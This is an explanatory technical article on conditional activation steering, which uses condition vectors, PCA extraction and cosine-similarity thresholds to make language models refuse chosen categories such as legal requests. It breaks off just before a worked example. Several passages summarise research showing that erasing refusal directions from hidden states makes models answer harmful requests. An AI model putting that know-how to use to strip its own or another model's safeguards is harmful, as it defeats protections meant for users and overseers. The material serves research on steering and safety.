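# Condition vectors and similarity thresholds for selective refusal in language models

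## Why a refusal vector needs a condition

Conditional activation steering (CAST) makes a language model refuse chosen kinds of requests, such as legal or medical questions, while still answering others. It changes the model's internal state at run time without changing its weights (the numbers set by training) or the user's prompt. Software compares that state with a stored direction for the category, the *condition vector*. If the similarity falls on the chosen side of a threshold, the software adds a second stored direction, the *refusal vector*, which pushes the model to refuse. Bruce W. Lee of the University of Pennsylvania and six co-authors at IBM Research proposed the method in a 2024 preprint, *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, and published the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025.

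The method combines a refusal vector with a newer condition vector. Researchers could already use the refusal vector alone to make a chat model refuse, but the model then refused nearly everything.

### Hidden states and how to steer them

A language model processes a *prompt*, the text it has to respond to, as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of *layers*. Each layer computes an update from the lists it receives and adds it to them. A token's list after a given layer is its *hidden state* at that layer, which much of the literature calls an activation. The model uses the last layer's output to predict the next token, appends that token to the text and repeats the process.

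Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter chat model built on Meta's Llama 3, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. A forty-token prompt therefore produces 1,280 hidden states, or about 5.2 million numbers. The 1.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 1.5 Chat has 24 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers.

One can treat a list of 4,096 numbers as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a vector of the same length as a direction in that space. A good deal of interpretability research suggests that models represent many concepts, at least roughly, as such directions. *Activation steering* exploits this. It picks a layer, takes the hidden state *h* there and adds a *steering vector* *v* to it:

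$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number α is the *strength*, and the next layer receives *h'* in place of *h*. If hidden states had only three numbers, a steering vector of (0.5, 0.1, −0.3) with a strength of 2 would change a state of (0.4, −1.2, 0.9) to (1.4, −1.0, 0.3). A negative strength shifts the state in the opposite direction. A large α can make the output incoherent, and a small one may do nothing. To find the vector, researchers usually run the model on examples that show a behaviour and on examples that do not, and derive the direction from the difference between the two sets of hidden states.

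### One direction for refusal, more or less

This recipe works well for refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the hidden states over a small set of harmful instructions and subtracted the average over a small set of harmless ones. Adding the resulting direction to the hidden states made the models refuse harmless requests. Removing the part of each hidden state that lies along this direction made them answer most of the harmful requests they would otherwise have declined.

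A *refusal vector*, then, is a direction that makes the model refuse when one adds it to the hidden states. (Lee and colleagues call it the behavior vector, because the same machinery can carry behaviours other than refusal.)

Later work has qualified Arditi's claim that a single direction mediates refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging. The search favored directions that induced refusal when added and, when erased, unlocked harmful answers without changing harmless ones. They found several directions that work independently of one another, as well as cones, which are regions of the space in which every direction controls refusal. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports no single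 direction whose removal stops refusal while leaving the output coherent.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the CAST paper, adds the newest qualification. It distinguishes refusal that a harmful request triggers through safety training from refusal in general contexts, such as when a model has been instructed to decline every request and the user asks how nuclear fission differs from fusion. On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, one direction was enough to induce and to suppress the safety-triggered kind, in agreement with Arditi. Even five directions together did not reliably control refusal in general contexts.

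That second result is relevant to selective refusal because a question about tenancy law is not harmful, and declining it resembles general refusal more than safety refusal. But Wang and colleagues require the directions to both induce and remove refusal, while an operator enforcing a rule such as "decline legal questions" only needs to induce it.

There is also some evidence that different refusal vectors work through a common mechanism. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) made refusal vectors by averaging and by two kinds of training, then traced which connections inside the model carried their effect. The vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.10 to 0.42, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. Yet the sets of connections overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and the set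 traced for one vector could carry most of the effect of another. The three kinds of vector were compared only on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, but the result may explain why a fairly crude refusal vector tends to be good enough.

### The vector does not choose

Inducing refusal is the easy part. Lee and colleagues added a refusal vector to Hermes 2 Pro and gave the model 500 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. The model refused 1.0% of them without the vector and 91.8% with it. In another of their examples, the small Qwen model declines to name two countries that use the euro.

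The term αv doesn't depend on the prompt, so a request for a recipe gets the same push toward refusal as a request for legal advice. If the model is already close to refusing a prompt, a lower strength may be enough to make it refuse, so one could hope to find a strength at which it refuses only the right prompts. One could also hope that a vector extracted from legal and medical requests would make the model refuse only those kinds of requests.

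In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate refusal vector from each of eleven sets of prompts that models decline for different reasons. The sets included hate speech, help with crimes, questions too incomplete to answer, requests beyond the model's abilities, and requests for professional advice that the model is not qualified to give. On Gemma 2 9B the vectors differed clearly, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular.

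They then added each vector in turn while the model answered 200 prompts, 100 that deserved refusal and 100 that were benign. They composed this test set so that the unsteered model refused half of each group, which makes it much harder than everyday traffic. As they raised the strength, refusals rose together in both groups. At the strengths they report, the vector from the professional-advice prompts made Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B refuse all 200 prompts. Qwen 7B refused every benign prompt and 97% of the rest. Nearly all the other vectors had similar effects. The choice of vector mostly changed the wording of the refusal. Some vectors produced professional disclaimers, others moral objections or short expressions of confusion.

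Erasing directions gave different results from adding them. On Gemma 2 9B, erasing a vector from any single category reversed at most 14.1% of the model's refusals across a mixed pool of harmful prompts, while erasing a vector computed from a mixture of all eleven sets reversed 81.1%. So the categories do differ inside the model, but one direction can still affect most of them if its examples are broad enough. These differences don't help an operator who wants to add refusal. Joad and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and note that much larger ones might behave differently. Within that range, there is fairly strong evidence that choosing a better refusal vector does not make refusal selective, so selectivity has to come from deciding when to add the vector.

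### Refusal by category

Safety training targets requests that are harmful almost anywhere, but many of the refusals an operator needs depend on the setting. No single list of forbidden subjects could therefore serve every operator. A company may want its general assistant to decline requests for legal advice, perhaps because of liability, but help with everything else. A health assistant should answer health questions and refuse other requests, including harmless ones for poems or travel plans. Lee and colleagues give the example of medical advice, which could do harm in some deployments but is the purpose of a medical chatbot.

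Retraining the model for each deployment is expensive and leaves the operator with a separate set of weights for every policy. Lee and colleagues also object that preference training, which adjusts a model towards the answers raters prefer, relies on reward signals that are subjective and hard to inspect. They want something closer to programming, with rules such as "if input is not about legal advice, then refuse" that an operator can write, edit and combine without changing the weights.

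Selective refusal requires hidden states to contain usable information about a prompt's subject, and that information must be readable without affecting the refusal mechanism. Lee and colleagues build on the observation that prompts of different categories produce distinct patterns in the hidden states. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) makes it more plausible that reading can be separated from refusing. It reports that hidden states at the end of the user's instruction cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, while those at the formatting tokens that follow cluster by whether the model will refuse. The two groupings do not always match. Leaving out those formatting tokens cut Llama 3 8B's refusals of harmful instructions from 96.0% to 58.9%. The result shows that a model can represent a prompt's harmfulness separately from whether it will refuse, though it might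 not represent harmfulness and a subject such as law equally clearly.

CAST therefore uses two vectors. It adds the refusal vector, familiar from Arditi's work, to the model's hidden states. The condition vector has the same length and comes from a similar procedure, but CAST only compares hidden states with it. This comparison and its settings form a *gate* that determines whether CAST adds the refusal vector. If the gate stays closed, the model runs without steering.

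Setting up such a rule takes four steps:

1. Collect contrasting prompts. For the condition these are prompts inside the category and prompts outside it; for refusal, the same instructions followed by the opening words of a refusal or of a compliant answer.
2. Extract the condition vector and the refusal vector from the model's hidden states on those examples.
3. Choose the gate's settings: the layer at which to compare, the threshold, and whether the condition counts as met above the threshold or below it. The refusal vector needs settings too, namely its strength and the layers at which to add it.
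4. Steer, by running the model with the gate in place.

The third step takes the most time. Lee and colleagues search for the gate's settings automatically but set the refusal vector's strength and layers by hand. They estimate that one can reproduce most of their experiments within an hour.

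## Extracting a condition vector from contrasting prompts

Lee and colleagues build a condition vector for legal requests from two lists of prompts, one of legal requests and one of other requests. They run the model on every prompt, average the hidden states within each prompt, subtract a common mean, and find the direction along which the points spread out most. They repeat this at every layer because a model may represent the same category in different directions at different layers. A 32-layer model yields 32 candidate vectors for one category, and the gate normally uses one of them.

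### The two datasets

Lee and colleagues built one dataset for the broad condition of harmfulness. They started from Sorry-Bench, a public test set that sorts harmful requests into 45 categories. For each request, they showed the open language model Mixtral 8x7B that request and two from other categories, then asked it for new questions that fit only the first request's category and keep a similar sentence format. This produced 90 prompts per category, or 4,050 in all. They then paired each harmful prompt with a random instruction from Alpaca as its harmless counterpart.

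Because the counterpart is chosen at random, the two lists differ in more than harmfulness. In one published pair, the harmful prompt is a three-sentence rant that ends by asking for insults to use on a mother-in-law, and the harmless one asks for three reasons why robots matter in manufacturing. These prompts also differ in length, tone and use of the first person.

The harmful test set may also be closer to the training data than it looks. It consists of 450 Sorry-Bench prompts that Lee and colleagues describe as unseen. But their procedure is to generate ten variations of every harmful prompt in Sorry-Bench, so the training data may well contain variations of the test prompts, even if not the prompts themselves.

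They built the other dataset, for topics, with much more control. They took 1,300 Alpaca prompts and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite each one five times, once for each of five topics: sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health consultation. With the originals, that makes six categories of 1,300 prompts each. They used 700 prompts per category for training and 500 for testing, which leaves 100 per category unaccounted for.

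When rewriting a prompt for each category, GPT-4o had to keep the sentence structure similar, begin with a given word, use roughly a given number of words, and stay within one or two sentences. Each rewrite had to make its category unmistakable without naming it or including aspects of the other categories. For example, "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three aspects of copyright law" in the legal version. The crime version asked for three actions for a heist, and the health version asked for three factors in digestive well-being.

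For the legal vector, the positive examples are the 700 legal training prompts. The negatives are all 3,500 training prompts from the other five categories, including the unmodified Alpaca ones. Lee and colleagues repeat each positive five times to match the number of negatives.

### From hidden states to one direction

A prompt of *T* tokens has *T* hidden states at layer *l*. For a condition vector, Lee and colleagues replace them with their average:

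$$\bar h_l = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_{l,t}$$

They want the average to represent the whole prompt, whereas for a refusal vector they average only over the opening words of the response.

They warn that averaging could introduce biases related to length, and suggest that the last token alone may be more informative when the contrasting prompts are long. For example, if a user pastes a long email and adds one legal question at the end, the question contributes only a small part of the average.

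Lee's library *activation_steering*, the code released with the paper, processes training prompts in batches of 32 and pads the shorter ones to the length of the longest. The option that averages over all tokens includes the padding tokens. If a 10-token prompt is in a batch whose longest prompt has 40 tokens, 30 of the 40 hidden states in its average come from padding. At run time, however, the gate processes prompts one at a time, without padding. This distortion is probably modest for the topic data, because the rewriting rules had GPT-4o keep all versions of a prompt to about the same length, but the harmfulness data has no comparable constraint.

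The next step is to subtract a mean, μ, from every average. Hidden states at a given layer tend to have a lot in common whatever the prompt is about, and this shared offset could otherwise dominate the analysis. Lee and colleagues credit the idea partly to *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023), which applied it to ordinary steering vectors. (The gate later scores hidden states without centring them, which affects the size of the scores.)

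What remains is a cloud of points around zero, one for each prompt. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the straight line through the centre of the cloud along which the points are most spread out. If the cloud were shaped like a cigar, this would be the cigar's long axis. The direction of that line is the *first principal component*, and Lee and colleagues use it as the condition vector:

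$$\text{vector}_l = \mathrm{PCA}\begin{pmatrix} h_1^+ - \mu_l \\ h_1^- - \mu_l \\ \vdots \\ h_n^+ - \mu_l \\ h_n^- - \mu_l \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mu_l = \frac{H_l^+ + H_l^-}{2}$$

Here *h*⁺ and *h*⁻ are the averaged hidden states of a positive and a negative prompt, and *H*⁺ and *H*⁻ denote all the positive and all the negative averages.

If the points spread most along some direction *c*, they spread equally along −*c*, and the software returns one of the two arbitrarily. Lee's library then projects every example onto the vector and reverses the vector if the positive prompt has a lower projection than its negative partner in most pairs. The sign is crucial for a refusal vector, since adding the reversed vector would suppress refusal. It doesn't affect the similarity score for a condition vector, because the two signs cancel in that calculation.

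PCA also doesn't use the labels that mark which prompts are legal. It finds the direction of largest spread, whatever causes it. Lee and colleagues write that this direction represents the most significant distinction between positive and negative examples, which is true only if the category is the biggest source of variation left in the data. Whether it is depends a good deal on which mean one subtracts.

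### Which mean to subtract

The paper's text defines μ as the mean over all examples, but its formula, read literally, adds two matrices with one row per prompt, which gives a separate midpoint for each pair. Lee's library offers both versions and a third option that takes differences.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, the first representing legal content and the second representing sentence form. One pair consists of a legal prompt at (1, 5) and a non-legal prompt at (−1, 5), and another consists of a legal prompt at (1, −5) and a non-legal prompt at (−1, −5). Across the four prompts, sentence form varies far more than legal content, but it is the same within each pair.

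| Option | What the code does before PCA | Data in the example | First principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pca_diff` | Subtracts each negative from its positive | (2, 0), (2, 0) | None, as there is no variation |
| `pca_center` | Subtracts one mean from all prompts | (1, 5), (−1, 5), (1, −5), (−1, −5) | (0, 1), sentence form |
| `pca_pairwise` | Subtracts each pair's own midpoint | (1, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0) | (1, 0), legal content |

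Only `pca_pairwise` recovers the legal direction. `pca_diff` fails because PCA software subtracts the mean of its input data. Here that mean is (2, 0), which is the difference between legal and non-legal prompts.

More generally, let *d* be the difference between the two prompts in a pair, δ the average of *d* over all pairs, and Σ the covariance within each list, meaning the way prompts on the same side scatter around their own mean. PCA then looks for the strongest direction in one of these matrices:

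$$\text{pca\_diff: } \mathrm{Cov}(d) \qquad \text{pca\_center: } \tfrac14\delta\delta^\top + \Sigma \qquad \text{pca\_pairwise: } \tfrac14\delta\delta^\top + \tfrac14\mathrm{Cov}(d)$$

The δ term reflects the difference between the two lists, and the rest is scatter that may be unrelated to the category. Pairing prompts at random makes ¼Cov(*d*) half of Σ, so `pca_pairwise` already halves the scatter. Pairing two rewrites of the same original should cancel more of it, because they share their first word, length and structure. Lee and colleagues don't say whether they paired the topic prompts this way.

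Repeating the positive prompts also affects which direction PCA finds. Suppose the six topic categories were all equally different from one another, and the prompts within each were identical. With 700 prompts from each category, centred on one common mean, PCA would find five equally strong directions, and the one that separates legal prompts from the rest would not stand out. Repeating the legal prompts five times gives that direction three times the variance of any other. Centring each pair on its midpoint instead, with legal prompts paired evenly with the other five categories, raises the ratio to six. Real categories are not equally distinct, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that balancing the lists substantially helps PCA isolate the legal direction.

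The library's defaults changed after the paper appeared at ICLR in April 2025. The change notes list a fix to a PCA centring bug in July 2025. In August, `pca_pairwise` was added and became the default, on the grounds that it gives results closer to those in the paper. Lee also updated the demonstration notebooks, but the worked example in the library's FAQ still uses `pca_center` for both vectors. Anyone who follows that example, or who ran the library before August 2025, may therefore have extracted a different condition vector from the one behind the published results. This makes a failed replication from before August 2025 weaker evidence against CAST.

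In *Two bugs in repeng*, the blogger bamdad tested `pca_diff` in repeng, a related library, using a fixed positive prompt about oceans and a varying list of negatives. The resulting vector matched the main direction of variation among the negatives exactly and had almost nothing to do with oceans. This is an extreme case, and bamdad makes no claim about normal use, where both sides vary. The post also reports that, for hidden states this long, repeng's PCA call uses a randomised algorithm without a fixed seed. Repeated runs on identical data gave vectors with cosine similarities as low as 0.52 for weak or abstract concepts. Lee's library builds on repeng and doesn't set a seed either. A subject like law is probably distinctive enough for the vector to be stable, but running the extraction twice and comparing the results is a quick check.

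One could also skip PCA and use δ itself, the *difference of means* that Arditi and colleagues used for refusal. Im and Li (2025) argue for this in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*. They prove that, among all fixed vectors one could add to the negative examples, the average difference brings them closest to their positive partners in mean squared distance. They also steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model on seven behaviours. On multiple-choice questions about refusal, the difference of means gave 90% accuracy, against 64% for PCA on differences and 66% for PCA on the hidden states themselves. On questions about self-awareness, accuracy was 80%, 32% and 32%. In their plot of another behaviour, the positive and negative examples differed along a direction nearly at right angles to the PCA vector.

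These results are evidence against `pca_diff` and `pca_center`, which correspond to the two PCA methods that Im and Li tested. They are weaker evidence about `pca_pairwise`, which keeps δ and, when pairs differ in a consistent way, points almost the same way as the difference of means. Im and Li also measured steering, while a condition vector is only used to distinguish prompts. The best direction for that depends on the scatter within each list as well as on the difference between the lists. Still, the difference of means is simpler, has no arbitrary sign and gives the same result on every run. Lee and colleagues leave a thorough comparison of extraction methods to future work.

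### Legal topics and legal advice

If every legal prompt were long and began with "Can", while the others were short and began with "Write", the extracted vector could represent length or grammar rather than legal content. The rewriting rules make this much less likely by keeping the first word, approximate length and structure the same.

The rules don't ensure that the legal prompts are requests for legal advice, however. The category is called "legal opinion", and one rule has GPT-4o write as a user instructing a machine to give one. Yet the published examples are requests for three aspects of copyright law, a summary of intellectual property law, and a creative summary of a court ruling on environmental protection. A student could ask any of these, since none describes a person's own legal situation or asks what to do about it. The health prompts are more mixed, since one is a request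 for a way to treat a common cold, which is at least close to advice.

This is a serious gap for the rule an operator is most likely to want. A company worried about liability would want the model to refuse a tenant who asks whether to withhold rent, but may be happy for it to explain what copyright is. The training data put the copyright question among the positives and contain no category of negative prompts that mention law without seeking advice. These examples can therefore yield, at most, a vector for legal subject matter. That vector might well detect the tenant's question too, but because of its subject rather than because it seeks advice. A tenant who describes a dispute without legal vocabulary could be harder to detect.

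The ban on mixing categories creates a similar gap. It excludes real questions about medical malpractice or sexual harassment law from both training and testing, because they belong to two categories at once.

The test prompts come from applying the same generator and rules to other Alpaca prompts. Lee and colleagues checked every test item by hand but changed none. Good results on this set therefore show that a vector works for new prompts written under the same rules, which is much easier than handling what users actually type. Performance may drop on real user prompts, since *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that steering vectors carry over reasonably well to different prompt settings but generally do worse there than in their original setting. That paper studied vectors added to hidden states, though, and a vector used only for detection might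 generalise better or worse.

### How many examples, and which ones

More prompts made the same way probably wouldn't help much. Lee and colleagues found that CAST's performance levels off fairly quickly as the number of examples grows, which they call *saturation*, while extraction time keeps rising in proportion because the model has to process every example. They attribute saturation to the fact that extraction only locates a representation the model already has, so results depend on how well the model represents the concept and how well the examples capture it. They also found the process fairly robust to small changes in the data, and didn't filter the training prompts beyond basic quality checks.

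Larger changes in the data can matter a lot, at least for refusal vectors. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) extracted refusal vectors from seven safety datasets and kept almost everything else the same. They used 128 refused and 128 answered prompts from each dataset and took the difference of means at one layer, using only the last prompt token. They then measured the share of prompts for which the vector could reverse the model's response at some strength, averaged over harmful prompts (to be answered) and benign prompts (to be refused). On Llama 3.1 8B, this share ranged from 0.667 for Do-Not-Answer to 0.960 for WildGuardMix. On Tülu 3 8B, a chat model with public training data, it ranged from 0.730 to 0.990 for the same two datasets.

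Bodin and colleagues suspected that the best examples come from a model's own training data. Three of the seven datasets were part of Tülu's training data, and on that model their vectors scored about 0.07 higher on average than those from the other four. But the same three were ahead by about 0.09 on Llama, which is not known to have trained on any of them, so the advantage seems to come from the datasets themselves. Much of it also comes from the poor results of Do-Not-Answer, without which the gaps shrink to about 0.01 on Tülu and 0.04 on Llama.

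They also combined the seven datasets into one pool and ranked the examples with several scores designed to recognise text that a model has seen in training. On Llama, random selections of 128 refused and 128 answered examples gave an average of 0.943, while the same number of examples ranked highest by one of these scores gave 0.489. So the choice of examples from a pool can make a vector much worse than usual, even when the method and the number of examples stay the same.

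Bodin and colleagues studied only refusal vectors, on two models built from the same base, so the size of these effects may not carry over to condition vectors. But for condition vectors too, once there are enough examples, what they contrast probably matters more than how many there are, which fits with saturation. An operator who wants a model to refuse requests for legal advice would probably gain more from a few dozen negatives that discuss law without asking for advice than from another thousand unrelated to law.

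## Scoring a prompt against the condition vector

CAST scores each new prompt against a category's condition vector and compares the score with a threshold. For the score, Lee and colleagues use the cosine similarity between the prompt's hidden state and that state's projection onto the condition vector. A higher score doesn't always mean that the prompt fits the category better. For example, a legal prompt can score lower on the legal vector than a prompt about cats, and the gate can still work.

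### From a hidden state to a yes or no

The projection of a hidden state *h* onto a condition vector *c* is the part of *h* that lies along *c*:

$$\mathrm{proj}_c h = \frac{c\,c^\top}{c\cdot c}\,h = \frac{c\cdot h}{c\cdot c}\;c$$

The dot product *c·h* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, so the fraction is a single number. The projection is *c* stretched or shrunk by that number, and reversed if the number is negative.

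Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors:

$$\mathrm{sim}(h,g)=\frac{h\cdot g}{|h|\,|g|}$$

Here |*h*| is the length of *h*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Lee and colleagues chose this measure because it depends on direction and not on length, so doubling every entry in *h* leaves the score unchanged.

Suppose the hidden state is *h* = (1, 2, 2) and the condition vector is *c* = (0.6, 0, −0.8). Their lengths are 3 and 1, and *c·h* is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1. The projection of *h* onto *c* is therefore −1 times *c*, or (−0.6, 0, 0.8), which also has length 1. Its dot product with *h* is 1, and dividing by the product of their lengths, 3, gives a score of 0.333.

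A step function *f* then turns the score *s* into a decision:

$$f(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s>\theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For some condition vectors the comparison has to run the other way, with the gate firing when *s* < θ. Putting the pieces together gives the full update:

$$h' = h + f\big(\mathrm{sim}(h,\mathrm{proj}_c h)\big)\cdot\alpha v$$

When *f* is 1, this is ordinary activation steering at full strength, so a prompt that barely passes the test gets the same push toward refusal as one that passes easily. Lee and colleagues mention that the function could be more complex, but they use only this one.

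The equation is a little misleading, because *h* stands for different things inside and outside the brackets. In Lee's library the score comes from one averaged state at the condition layer, while the refusal vector goes into the states of individual tokens at other layers. A fuller version would be:

$$h'_{l,t} = h_{l,t} + f\big(\mathrm{sim}(\bar h_k,\mathrm{proj}_{c_k}\bar h_k)\big)\cdot\alpha v_l$$

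where *k* is the condition layer, *l* is a behavior layer and *t* is a token. In the library's tutorial on refusing harmful requests, *k* is 7 and *l* runs from 15 to 23.

### Which tokens go into the score

By default, the library averages the hidden states of all the prompt's tokens, as it does when extracting condition vectors, and scores the average. It does this once, when the model first processes the prompt.

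Scoring the average hidden state can give a different result from averaging the tokens' scores. If two tokens project onto *c* by equal amounts in opposite directions, their projections cancel in the average. Tokens with long hidden states also count for more. If one token out of forty had a state a hundred times as long as each of the others, it would contribute more than the other 39 combined. If that were the opening token, which is the same in every prompt, much of the average would be the same whatever the user asked. How much would depend on the length of the prompt.

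The average also includes text that the user didn't write, because the library wraps the prompt in the chat template, the formatting that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. These few tokens hardly matter in a long prompt, but could make up half the average for a question of five or six words. When scoring a prompt, the library also includes the marker that opens the model's turn, which it leaves out when extracting the vector.

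A system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) could have a much larger effect. With 500 tokens of instructions and a 20-token question, the question supplies under 4% of the states in the average. A threshold chosen on questions alone would probably not work, so an operator should choose it on prompts that include the same instructions. Earlier turns of a conversation would also dilute a new question.

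The library can instead score only the last token's state, which can contain information from all earlier tokens. An operator who uses this option should probably also extract the condition vector from the last token, because otherwise the vector and the state come from different token positions.

The code has another mismatch, between extraction and scoring. For a vector labelled layer 7, the library extracts the vector from the states that come out of layer 7, but at run time it computes the score on the states that go into layer 7, which are the output of layer 6. Each layer only adds an update to its input, so the two sets of states should be fairly similar. The threshold search also uses the run-time scores, so it can compensate for a change in their size. Still, the vector may not be quite the best one for the states used in scoring.

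### The score is an absolute cosine

Substituting the projection into the cosine formula simplifies the score considerably. This simplification follows from the definitions above, though Lee and colleagues do not present it. It applies to the score as defined so far, without the tanh function that they add in practice.

The dot product of *h* with its projection is (*c·h*)²/|*c*|², and the length of the projection is |*c·h*|/|*c*|. So:

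$$\mathrm{sim}(h,\mathrm{proj}_c h)=\frac{(c\cdot h)^2/|c|^2}{|h|\cdot|c\cdot h|/|c|}=\frac{|c\cdot h|}{|h|\,|c|}=|\cos(h,c)|$$

The similarity score is the absolute value of the ordinary cosine between the hidden state and the condition vector. In the three-number example, the cosine between *h* and *c* is −0.333 and the score is 0.333. (If *c·h* is exactly zero, the projection has no direction and the score is undefined, but with thousands of numbers per state this should practically never happen.)

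The score is therefore never negative, and the sign of the condition vector doesn't matter. Two prompts whose cosines have opposite signs can also get the same score. If one prompt has a cosine of 0.04 with the legal vector and another has −0.04, both score 0.04, even though this is about as clear a difference as the vector can produce.

Taking the absolute value seems like a serious flaw. Extraction centres the data, which puts legal and non-legal prompts on opposite sides of zero, and the absolute value removes the sign that distinguishes them. The gate can separate them only because scoring does not centre the data.

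### Why a category can score lower than other prompts

Extraction subtracts the mean, but every state the gate scores still includes it. The mean usually has some component along *c*, called the *offset*, which shifts both groups of prompts in the same direction. A large enough offset puts both groups on the same side of zero.

Suppose every hidden state has length 10 and *c* has length 1. Prompts in the category lie 0.08 above the mean along *c*, and other prompts lie 0.08 below it. Each score is then the size of offset plus shift, divided by 10. These numbers are invented, but they show what the offset does:

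| Offset along *c* | *c·h*, category | *c·h*, others | Score, category | Score, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| 0.04 | 0.12 | −0.04 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| 0 | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.48 | 0.032 | 0.048 |

With an offset of 0.40, the category prompts score higher than the others. With an offset of −0.40, they score lower, because they are still further along *c* but that now puts them closer to zero. With no offset, both groups score 0.008 and the gate cannot distinguish them, even though the vector separates them as well as in the other rows.

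The difference between the two scores is twice the smaller of the offset and the shift (ignoring signs), divided by the length of the state. The offset therefore preserves the whole difference exactly when it is at least as large as the shift.

This would explain why someone has to choose the comparison direction for each vector. Lee and colleagues say only that layers may represent the same condition in different directions. In the library's tutorial for Hermes 2 Pro, the gates for ordinary prompts, crime planning and legal opinions fire when similarity is below the threshold, while those for hate speech, health consultation and sexual content fire when it is above. The subjects don't obviously explain this split. It could easily come from the sign of each vector's offset, which has little to do with the category's meaning.

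A simpler score would keep the sign of the cosine instead of taking its absolute value. Extraction already orients each vector towards the category, so prompts in the category would normally score higher whatever the offset, and there would be no need to choose the comparison direction. Centring the states at run time while keeping the absolute value would remove the offset and could produce the blind case in the table.

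The formula creates two further problems, although neither has to be common in practice. The first is that an extreme prompt can fall on the wrong side of the threshold. With an offset of −0.40 and a threshold of 0.040, the gate fires whenever *c·h* lies between −0.40 and 0.40. A strongly legal prompt with a projection of 0.45 would score 0.045 and fail to trigger the gate. That would take a shift of 0.85, more than ten times the typical one, so it isn't much of a concern here. The margin is much smaller with an offset of only 0.04 and a gate that fires above 0.008. An unrelated prompt with a projection of −0.09 would trigger that gate, and the typical unrelated prompt is already at −0.04.

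The second is that the score depends on the rest of the hidden state. Scaling every number in the state equally leaves the cosine similarity unchanged, but adding length in other directions lowers it. In the last row of the table, an unrelated prompt has a projection of −0.48 and scores 0.048. If its state had a length of 15 instead of 10, with the same projection, it would score 0.032, the same as a prompt in the category.

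### How small the scores are

The thresholds in the tutorial for the six categories run from 0.016 to 0.05, on a scale where 1 would mean that the state points exactly along the vector. For comparison, two random directions in a space of *n* dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

In the 4,096 dimensions of Hermes 2 Pro, unrelated directions would score 0.0125 on average. The tutorial's thresholds are only about 1.3 to 4 times that. Roughly 31% of random directions would score above the lowest threshold, and about one in 700 above the highest. At a score of 0.038, the threshold for legal prompts, the projection accounts for 0.14% of the squared length of the hidden state.

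This comparison is not a significance test, because real hidden states are not random directions. They share a large common component, they vary much more in some directions than in others, and the condition vector itself comes from the same model's states. Scores no larger than chance would produce can still separate two categories if the prompts within each category score very consistently. The separation depends on how much the two groups of scores overlap, which can't be determined from the size of the threshold. The comparison does show that a score of 0.04 doesn't measure "how legal" a prompt is in any everyday sense.

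Scores can also be much larger on other models. Lee and colleagues report that useful thresholds for Hermes 2 Pro fell between 0.0 and 0.1 for various conditions, but that the harmfulness condition on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, worked best between 0.4 and 0.6. Zephyr's hidden states also have 4,096 numbers, so the score expected by chance is 0.0125 there as well. A much larger offset along the vector could explain the difference, but this is a guess without the underlying projections. A threshold is meaningful only for its own model and vector, so it should not be copied from one model to another.

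### What tanh changes

In practice, Lee and colleagues apply one more function to the projection, the hyperbolic tangent:

$$\mathrm{sim}\big(h,\tanh(\mathrm{proj}_c h)\big)$$

The library applies tanh to each number in the projection separately. The only reason given is "more predictable behavior". Tanh barely changes numbers close to zero and squeezes large ones, so every result lies between −1 and 1. It turns 0.1 into 0.0997, 0.5 into 0.46, 1 into 0.76, and 5 into almost exactly 1.

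Whether this matters depends on the size of the numbers in the projection. A state of length 10 with a score of 0.048 has a projection of length 0.48. If that length is spread fairly evenly over 4,096 numbers, each is around 0.0075. At that size tanh changes a number by about 0.002%, so the score is still practically equal to the absolute cosine.

The tanh step starts to matter when some entries of the projection approach 1, either because the hidden states are very long or because the condition vector is concentrated in a few entries. Tanh shrinks the largest entries by the greatest factor, which turns the projection away from *c* and so changes the cosine. Shrinking every entry by the same factor would have no effect, since the cosine ignores length. The tanh step may make the behaviour more predictable because it stops a single huge entry from dominating the projection.

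Applying tanh also means that the properties of the absolute cosine hold only approximately. Suppose *h* = (8, −14) and *c* points along (5, 1). The projection is (5, 1), and the score without tanh is 0.316. With tanh, the projection becomes roughly (1, 0.76), and the score is −0.131. A score can therefore be negative, although this takes much larger entries than the Hermes 2 Pro scores suggest. Reversing the condition vector still makes no difference, because the projection is the same before tanh is applied.

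### Eight prompts at a threshold of 0.038

Lee, Padhi and colleagues, in *CAST*, a demonstration notebook from IBM, apply a legal gate to Hermes 2 Pro and print the score for each prompt. The notebook runs on AISteer360, another IBM library, with the vectors supplied in advance. It uses layer 7 and a threshold of 0.038, which came from an automatic search on labelled prompts. The gate refuses legal requests if the score is below the threshold:

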